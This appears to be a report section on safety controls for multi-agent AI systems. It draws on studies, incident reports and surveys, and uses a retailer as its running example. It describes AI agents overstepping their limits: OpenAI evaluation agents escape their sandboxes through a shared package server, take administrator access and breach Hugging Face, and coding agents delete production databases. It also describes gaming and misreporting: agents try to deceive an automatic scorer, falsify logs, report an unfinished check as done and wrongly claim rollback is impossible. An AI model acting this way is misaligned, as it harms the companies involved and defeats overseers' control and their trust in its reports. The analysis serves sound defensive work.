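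An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. But the researchers concluded that the models had agreed because the test was flawed, so some apparent shared errors may be correct answers that the test marked wrong.

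These agreement rates can't be used for s, the share of errors that two models have in common, in the earlier calculation of how many mistakes get past a reviewer. The rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the refund agent makes 200 errors, and another model would make the same mistake in 40 of those cases and get the other 160 right. The two models agree in 100% of the cases where both are wrong, but the second model shares only 20% of the refund agent's errors.

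Neither study had one model check another's work. A reviewer sees a proposed answer and perhaps extra evidence, and this information could help it find the error or persuade it to accept the answer. The retailer could test this by giving refunds that staff know were wrong to two reviewers, one running on the refund agent's model and one on a different model. If both see the same evidence, the difference in how many errors they miss shows how much using a different model helps.

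The retailer also can't rely on a model maker's reputation. Claude resisted copying in Vaid's tests, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

A reviewer with too much authority can itself cause harm. The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, by computationalphilosopher, describes an informal test with six coding agents, one of which worked against the rest. When that agent was made the auditor, it used its authority to insert incorrect calculations into all the main simulation scripts. One experiment can't show how often this would happen, but an auditor with read-only access couldn't have changed the scripts.

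### Two coding agents against one

Agents can also fail at shared work without breaking any rules. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley studied records of failed runs and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each of the three broader categories, based on over 200 runs from seven systems. The examples come from *Aegis* (2025).

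| Category | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | An agent departs from its assigned role | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information another needs | 36.94% |
| Task verification | An agent skips a necessary check | 21.30% |

The taxonomy gives testers a list of failures to look for. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided, or whether an extra reviewer would have prevented the 21% that involve checking.

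*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents with one on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task is to build two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. In the team version, two agents each build one feature in a separate copy of the code and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. In the solo version, one agent builds both.

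Of the five models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time when working in pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent with the same workload. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell as the number of agents grew.

| Agents | Tasks completed successfully |
|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% |
| 3 | 46.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% |

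Some of this fall is expected if each new agent adds a feature that can fail. If the features succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

Messages between agents reduced conflicts between edits for most of the models, but didn't significantly raise their success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. But the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

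The retailer could have the same problem if one agent records refunds in pounds and another in pence. Locks and version checks would stop them from overwriting each other's records, but the totals would still be wrong. The retailer would have to specify the unit and test the combined result.

Khatua and colleagues also examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the report. Agents could avoid this by sending the code change with the report so that the partner can verify it.

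### Faults introduced on purpose

Testers can also cause failures deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in the messages between agents. These faults are often too rare or too dependent on timing to reproduce in normal use. The earlier systems the paper lists include AgentChaos, which alters the model's responses, and MAS-FIRE, which covers message faults along with other failures in groups of agents.

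*Aegis* applies this approach to the Berkeley taxonomy. A program intercepts one agent and either changes what it reads or corrupts what it sends, so the tester knows which agent caused the failure and how. The resulting 9,533 recorded runs can be used to test whether a monitor correctly identifies the source of a failure, but they don't show how often each fault occurs in real use.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends introducing faults where one agent hands work to another, because an error can gain authority each time an agent passes it on. In the shop, a tester could change "customer says a manager agreed" to "manager agreed" in the intake agent's summary. If the approval agent has access to the manager's messages and still pays, the retailer knows that the agent isn't checking them.

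### How often rollback rescues a task

The tests of AgentRewind, which returns an agent and its files to an earlier checkpoint, measure recovery most directly. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent on GPT-5.4 had failed the same requirement five times in a row. They made two identical copies of each failed state and told both agents to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, and those that had to continue from the failed state completed 8%.

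Rewinding rescued 15 of the 50 tasks instead of 4, but the other 35 still failed. A program also helped the agents by checking each submission and describing the first unmet requirement. The retailer's agents might not get this help, because a bad refund may produce no error message.

Across all 82 tasks in the benchmark, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts is simpler, but it discards good work along with bad. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, starting over succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 83.1% for AgentRewind.

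Zhuang and colleagues also tried a separate model that reviewed each action and rejected those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, agents under review completed markedly fewer tasks than agents that just continued. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both groups completed about as many. The test measured only completed work, so it shows a possible drawback of review but not how much harm the reviewer prevented.

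Other undo systems work in narrower settings. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* lists WebRollback, which restores earlier states while an agent browses the web, and BacktrackAgent, which detects errors and steps back while an agent uses a graphical interface. Like AgentRewind, both are designed for a single agent's run.

Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered.

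| What a rewind restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and the agent's context, with notes from earlier attempts | 87.8% |
| Files and notes, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no notes | 51.2% |
| Context and notes, but not the files | 43.9% |
| No rewind; the agent continued | 62.2% |

When the agent's context was rewound but its files weren't, success was lower than with no rewind. The agent's memory no longer matched its files. The retailer could create the opposite mismatch if it restored its database but left the agents' context unchanged. That context might still show a refund as paid or an order as closed. It would be safer to restart the agents with an empty context and a short note from staff on what went wrong.

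## Case report: shared credentials and overload at OpenAI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI took over a package server they shared, overloaded it and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is relevant to all five controls, although nobody set it up to test them. Most of the facts come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds an outside view. METR evaluates AI models and did this work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

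### One server for many sandboxes

OpenAI trains and evaluates models by running them as agents, each in its own sandbox. Most of the agents in this case were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without direct internet access. It also switched off some of its product safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

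OpenAI ran an internal package server, using the commercial product Artifactory, to keep the agents from downloading software from public sites. By design, many workloads shared a credential for this server. METR notes that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so agents in separate sandboxes could see traces of each other's downloads.

Agents that couldn't solve a task often started looking for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI, the evaluation's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

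### From a note to an intrusion

| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Others find it and add their own. | |
| 26 May | They reach the internet through a flaw in the server. | Around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | They gain administrator access to the server. | |
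| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4 July | Their sustained activity makes the server unavailable. | |
| 5–6 July | | It takes the server offline, revokes the agents' credentials, removes the shared credential from new workloads and starts a rebuilt server. |
| 7 July | | It resumes the evaluations. |
| 8 July | They reach the internet again and open a new message channel. | |
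| 11–13 July | They break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. | |
| 19 July | They break into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff begin stopping the evaluation. |

The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The shared credential already allowed agents to write files to the server, so leaving the note required no break-in. In June, agents used the same credential and a flaw in the server to gain administrator access.

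The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The run continued, and OpenAI didn't take the server offline for another eight days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise how significant the messages were.

The repairs had some effect, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the new server started and were exchanging messages again later that day.

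By then, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

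OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to find solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In a sample of 100 agents, this seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents by motive, and METR considers the two motives hard to separate.

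Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had collected. OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them.

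### How each control fared

Neither investigation assessed the five controls as such, so several of these verdicts are inferences.

| Control | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Apparently absent | OpenAI states that its automatic reviewer was not in use. That nothing else took its place is an inference. |
| Separate identities | Absent on the package server until 5 July, unclear afterwards | OpenAI states that many workloads shared a credential, but not what replaced it. |
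| Rate limits | Absent or insufficient | Inferred from the outage |
| Conflict tests | Apparently absent | Inferred, because neither investigation mentions any |
| Rollback | Present but insufficient | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the agents took it over again. |
| Independent logs | Present but insufficient | Monitoring raised alerts, but the response was late. |

**Separate identities.** Because the agents shared a credential, the server's records probably couldn't show which agent had left a note or created an account. METR had to trace each message by searching the transcripts of individual runs for the action that wrote it.

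Withdrawing the credential from new workloads did not end the communication. According to METR, the new channel needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Willison, working from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the channel used a part of the server that required no login. Separate identities alone may not have been enough, because an agent's own credential makes no difference where the server accepts anonymous requests. Even if the server had required every agent to log in under its own name, the board would have worked as long as agents could write where others could read. OpenAI would have known which agent wrote each message, but to prevent the messages it would also have had to limit what each agent could write and see.

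The agents had chosen their own names on the board, and on 13 July one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. METR counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had published a key for checking signatures. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it. Even a valid signature showed only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, which didn't establish that the agent had authority to give orders.

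**Separation of duties.** Agents with administrator access to the package server could create more administrator accounts, apparently without anyone else's approval. OpenAI later removed 22 such accounts. Requiring staff to approve new administrators might have helped, but probably only if a separate system enforced the rule, because the agents had become administrators by exploiting a flaw in the package server.

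OpenAI's coding product has an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls needing extra permissions. The evaluations ran without it. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. However, these tests applied the reviewer to actions the agents had already taken, and an agent blocked at the time might have tried something else.

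The agents also set up an approval system that let them hold or veto each other's actions, but it worked unevenly. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. In another case, an agent asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and ethical concerns stopped the plan. These checks did little to restrain the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% joined, and many of them recognised that it was outside their task. Since nearly all ran on the same model and were trying to cheat the same scorer, their approval of each other's actions added little independent judgement.

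**Rate limits.** OpenAI doesn't say whether it limited requests to the package server. If it did, the limits were too loose to prevent the outage on 4 July. The rebuilt server also carried heavy traffic. METR's counts imply that the group added about 9,000 entries an hour to the message board. That was fewer than eight per agent, so a cap on each agent alone could easily have failed to restrict the traffic.

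An alarm on the total number of entries would probably have detected the problem. By 19 July, the part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which only about 1.2 million belonged to the board. From a first inspection, METR judged that less than 5% of the others looked like ordinary use of the server. Most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tasks.

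OpenAI gave each agent a reasoning budget, in some cases far larger than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. The budgets limited how long each agent could work, but not how much load the group could put on the server.

**Conflict tests and rollback.** OpenAI expected the agents to be isolated from each other, so it may have seen no need to test them together. A simple test would have had one agent write to the server, then checked whether an agent in another sandbox could see the result. The agents did interfere with each other once they shared files and accounts. One agent asked another to hold off on changing a shared code repository, then found that the other had overwritten it anyway. The first agent rushed to restore its own version before a job ran with the wrong one.

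OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours later. It kept the old server's storage as evidence, and the new server started without the agents' messages. But the rebuild did not change OpenAI's internal research model, which the company had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the agents started on 7 July probably did not need to see the old messages to think of leaving their own.

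Leftover data can undermine a recovery. In a later case, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access. Rebuilding the server also could not undo the copying of Hugging Face's private data.

**Independent logs.** OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so the failure was partly in how OpenAI responded. No alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening, and the intrusion had been over for six days by the 19 July alert. That alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff only began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but an agent that holds them could threaten the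 monitoring's independence.

The agents also tried to tamper with records of their own actions. METR found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

The records were good enough to reconstruct most of the incident. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July. Some of the rest was missing because sandboxes had been reset.

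### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI removed the package server from the research environment. Its longer-term plan covers access, isolation, monitoring and incident response, and parts of it were still in development when the report was published.

OpenAI is restricting research systems' network access to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk agents are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. The only exception is a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Agents and the services they use should also be unable to change their own network limits.

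OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, which separates it more strongly from the computer underneath. Two independent layers restrict the code's network connections, so a fault in one should not expose everything. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents still share. It is also building tools that use its own models to search regularly for weaknesses in these defences.

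Monitoring will cover models' tool calls and the reasoning they write before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to page someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but OpenAI says automatic shutdown when nobody responds is still in development.

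OpenAI's changes to incident response may matter more than its new monitoring. OpenAI says the monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, and that may be true, but staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. The incident response changes will define which behaviour requires escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause a run or approve a restart. Such rules could have led to a different decision on 27 June or 7 July.

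The plan doesn't mention giving each agent its own identity or capping the group's total requests. Its closest measure to a rate limit is a system that detects unusual volumes of network traffic. Removing the package server avoids the need for both controls there, but a retailer whose agents have to share an orders database can't do the same.

### How far the evidence reaches

The agents worked under unusual conditions. They had been asked to attack software, many of their tasks may have been impossible, and most ran on a model trained for persistence. In preliminary tests, the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so agents in an ordinary business would probably behave better. But a hundredfold reduction spread evenly over 700 agents would still leave about seven, and one agent's discovery can be enough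 if the others can read it. The first notes in May also came from agents doing more ordinary work, and the agent that left the original note needed a missing file of protein data.

This account comes largely from OpenAI, whose systems failed. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's investigator, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its remedies. Nearly all the data METR examined dates from 7 July or later. The accounts of the decision on 27 June, the details of the repairs and the break-in on 19 July therefore rest on OpenAI's word.

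METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and couldn't rule out that it had misled them, a particular concern because the same model had taken part in the attack.

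Press coverage adds little independent evidence about the controls. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* relies mainly on OpenAI's report for its account of the missed warnings. It also says Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which could lead to the release of more documents.

It is also impossible to tell how much any one change helped, because OpenAI made several within two days and there is no comparison case. On 5 and 6 July, it withdrew the shared credential, closed the known flaws, restricted requests and erased the old messages. On 7 July, it launched a large new group of agents. To isolate the effect of separate identities, OpenAI could give the same tasks to two groups of agents on sealed copies of the server, with individual credentials as the only difference.

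## Case reports: deleted databases and failed recovery

A single agent with access to live data can also do serious damage. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted two companies' production databases, which held their live records. Both companies got their data back, although both owners at first had reason to think it was gone.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an app for it on Replit, which supplies both the coding agent and the hosting. He described what he wanted and the agent wrote the code. According to SaaStr, after more than 100 hours of this work, the agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

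The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete live records without another credential. Replit used one database for both development and the live app, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr says the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty. Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned for another session, but he doesn't say when the deletion happened, so we don't know how long it went unnoticed.

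The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports, based on his posts, that by 19 July he had found that rollback did work. Fortune (2025) says that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself.

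Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he also said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents. Replit's documentation did say that a rollback includes "any database changes" and affects the whole development environment, according to a passage quoted by The Stack. Rollback may therefore have restored the live data only because development and production shared a database.

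Replit then began giving each app two databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent the missing documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode can enforce a real freeze. On 20 July, the agent broke the freeze again, seconds after Lemkin posted that Replit had no way to enforce one.

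When development and production use separate databases, rolling back the development environment no longer restores live data, so production needs its own backups, which Replit now offers on a schedule. A user who restores the wrong backup needs Replit's support staff to recover the data it replaced.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting provider Railway. The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request,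 and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete any volume in the account. Railway's programming interface required no confirmation and treated the request like one from the company's own scripts. A separate identity for the agent would have helped only if the agent had been unable to use this token, and a rate limit wouldn't have stopped the deletion because it took only one request.

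Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Firms that had signed up in those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

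Railway's account comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and differs from Crane's on three points.

| Question | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had less power? | No, every token can do everything. | Yes, narrower types existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. |
| Where were the backups? | In the deleted volume | The request made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite. |
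| What did PocketOS recover? | Data up to three months before | All its data |

The last difference comes from timing, since Crane wrote the day after the deletion and Tom's Hardware also reports the later recovery. The disagreement about the backups is harder to settle, because Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

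Both men may be partly right about the token. Abdelwahab says Railway could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but he doesn't describe one that allows domain changes and forbids deletions. If Crane had limited his token to the production environment, where he presumably needed it, the agent could probably still have deleted the volume.

Crane quotes documentation from Cursor, the tool maker, as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but neither he nor Abdelwahab includes a response from the company. Crane gives a lot of weight to the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's own account is weak evidence of why it acted. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong even about whether rollback worked. The token and the deletion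 request are better evidence, and both sides agree on those.

Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its programming interface didn't. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, includes code that deletes a volume immediately unless the caller asks for the delay. It would be safer to apply the delay by default. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface and the backups.

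The delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time. Ten minutes was fast enough, but a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that closes for the weekend would depend on Railway's email warning. The delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes seeing a volume still listed, assuming the deletion had failed and repeating it. An agent that made the same assumption might look for another way to delete the data.

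Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, probably wouldn't meet that standard, because an agent can type a name. Approval through a separate channel, such as a text message to a staff member, would work better if the agent can't read the messages.

### GitLab, 2017

GitLab, which hosts code for software developers, had a similar accident before AI agents existed. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the company kept its database on one server and a live copy on another. Heavy load broke the copying, so an engineer emptied the second server to copy the database afresh. When the new copy didn't seem to start, an engineer tried to clear the second server again but ran the command on the main one. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, after it had removed about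 300 GB. Neither server now had a usable database, so staff looked for backups.

| Backup | What staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to separate storage | The storage was empty. The export program was the wrong version and kept failing, and the mail system rejected its warnings. |
| Disk snapshots from the cloud provider | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers, because staff assumed the other backups were enough. |
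| Daily snapshot for the staging environment | It was almost 24 hours old. |
| Extra staging snapshot | It was about six hours old. An engineer had happened to take it by hand for a test. |

GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot. Copying it took around 18 hours because staging ran on cheap disks with a speed of only about 60 megabits a second. The company permanently lost about six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

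The staging copy also lacked webhooks, the settings for notifying other programs of events. GitLab routinely removes them for testing, so staff had to recover them from a second copy. Staff raised the record-number counters by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse numbers from the lost six hours. A retailer that builds idempotency keys from record numbers should do the same. Otherwise a new refund could get the same key as a refund paid before the restore, and the payment service would treat it as a repeat and send no money.

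GitLab found that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. Its planned fixes included hourly snapshots, backup monitoring, automated restore tests and a named owner for data durability.

GitLab was supposed to keep its exports in separate storage, where the mistaken command couldn't reach them, but there were no exports. The first restore drill would have exposed this. An ordinary drill might not have exposed the weakness at PocketOS, because a volume backup could have loaded while the volume still existed. To find that weakness, a tester would have to delete a test volume with the kind of token an agent might find, then try to restore it.

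Railway's offsite copies appear to have been inaccessible with the token, as independent backups must be, but Crane couldn't restore them himself and had to wait for Railway. The retailer should base its recovery time estimates only on backups that its own staff have successfully restored.

### No well-sourced conflict between agents

The Replit and PocketOS incidents each involved only one agent. There seems to be no well-sourced public case in which two or more agents damaged a company's live records by conflicting with each other. The closest is OpenAI's 2026 incident, in which one agent overwrote another's changes to a shared code repository, but those agents were taking an evaluation.

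This doesn't show that such conflicts are rare. A deleted database stops the business and gets attention, but a double refund is easily mistaken for a bookkeeping error. If the agents share a login, the company may never learn that two of them were involved. The public cases therefore support restricting credentials and testing restores much better than they support conflict tests.

### Why public reports give no failure rate

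Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days from the first action to disclose an incident. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full disclosure of the root cause, and 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. These are far too few to compare models or to say which missing control causes the most harm.

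The typical delay may well be longer than 70 days, because an incident from August 2026 could enter the collection only if the company disclosed it within weeks. Other companies will disclose later or not at all.

The number of public reports depends on three things:

public reports = amount of agent use × failure rate × share of failures reported

Manifold's count covers only reported failures. Its 59 reports would mean 590 failures if companies report one in ten, or 59,000 if they report one in a thousand. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how much companies used agents over the same period. In a ServiceNow survey covered by ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, 88% of UK firms reported an agent-related security incident in the past year, though the survey may include much milder events than Manifold's count does.

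Companies also don't report a random selection of failures. Suppose agents delete 1,000 databases and backups quickly restore 900 of them. If the public hears about 1% of the quick recoveries and 40% of the serious losses, it will hear about nine backups that worked and 40 that didn't. Backups would seem to fail 82% of the time instead of 10%.

The available records can also be wrong. The OECD publishes incident summaries written by AI. Its *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss", although the rollback had worked. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss but omits the later recovery. Several articles about the same incident don't necessarily confirm each other either. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine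 seconds*, for example, takes its account of the deletion from Crane's post.

People who compile incident lists also have to decide what counts as an agent incident. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue* includes an outage that AWS blamed on a user's access permissions rather than on AI autonomy. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations and warns that totals are meaningless when a list mixes the two.

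Common reporting rules could fix some of this. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, that would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records. Those records could help explain why the mishaps happened. Estimating a failure rate would also require companies to report how much they use agents, and comparing controls would require data on how often each one stopped or reversed a mistake.

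## Surveys of practice and official guidance

Public incident reports don't show how many companies use the five controls, so the main evidence comes from surveys. Many of the figures come from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing identities, including those of agents, and so benefits if companies think they need more of it. JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* reports a survey of 800 IT leaders, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. All worked at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees that mainly used Google Workspace, so the results may not hold for larger firms or those that use Microsoft's office software. JumpCloud announced the results on 14 July 2026 in a press release, *New Study* (2026).

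Of the organisations surveyed, 21% had adopted governance controls for non-human identities, which are software accounts. This was the least common of ten recommended practices, and the average organisation had adopted 3.1 of the ten. A quarter required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand, 44% relied on automated review afterwards, and 26% gave agents full autonomy without human review.

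JumpCloud doesn't print the survey questions, so it's hard to know what respondents meant. Suppose the retailer requires approval for refunds above £100 but lets the intake agent change customers' bank details on its own. Its IT manager could honestly say either that the retailer reviews high-risk actions or that it doesn't.

An earlier survey report, JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), came out in April and covered identities and emergency stops in more detail. Apple World Today (2026) and Channel Insider's *JumpCloud Report Finds AI Agent Security Gaps Widening* give several of its figures.

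| Practice | What organisations reported | JumpCloud report |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | 53% use individually scoped machine identities; 37% use shared service accounts | April |
| Controls over non-human identities | 21% have them | July |
| Human review before high-risk actions | 25% require it | July |
| Central view of agents, the closest figure to an inventory | 59% lack one | April |
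| Central way to stop an agent | 55% lack one; 33% can only disable agents system by system | April |

Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer about credentials, since the figures total 126% once the 36% who reported "secretless" access are included. A company among the 53% may therefore still have some agents that share a login like "shop-bot". Or it may give every agent its own name but never review what those agents can access, which could explain why far fewer companies report governance controls.

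### Did human review really fall from 40% to 25%?

According to JumpCloud, the share of organisations that required human review before high-risk actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share that allowed full autonomy rose from 11% to 26%. These figures don't support the press release's headline, "Most Organizations Have Abandoned Human AI Oversight", because only 40% of organisations required this review to begin with.

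If the 800 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 25% would be only about three points either way. Changes between the surveys are a bigger concern. JumpCloud calls its trends "directional" because the surveys differed in question wording, answer options, mix of respondents and screening by office software. The rise in the share of organisations with more non-human identities than human ones, from 53% in JumpCloud's announcement of the earlier results to 83% in July, also looks suspicious. Some of that increase may be real, but a different sample could easily account for part of it.

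Companies may also have moved to more demanding uses of agents. Channel Insider reports that 48% of companies in the testing phase required human approval for high-risk actions, compared with 29% of those that used agents in critical roles. A move from testing to critical use would therefore lower the overall share even if each group's rate stayed the same, but this alone could hardly bring it below 29%. A result of 25% suggests that companies also loosened their rules, or that the two surveys measured different things.

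The press coverage doesn't independently confirm these findings. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* repeats the 21% figure and the fall in human review, but a JumpCloud executive wrote it.

### Surveys from other organisations

*The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security*, published on 26 January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is probably the closest thing to an independent survey. The association surveyed IT and security professionals and found that most organisations still managed AI identities with older tools and manual processes. This supports JumpCloud's general picture but not its exact percentages. The association concludes that AI mostly magnifies existing problems with software accounts, such as unclear ownership.

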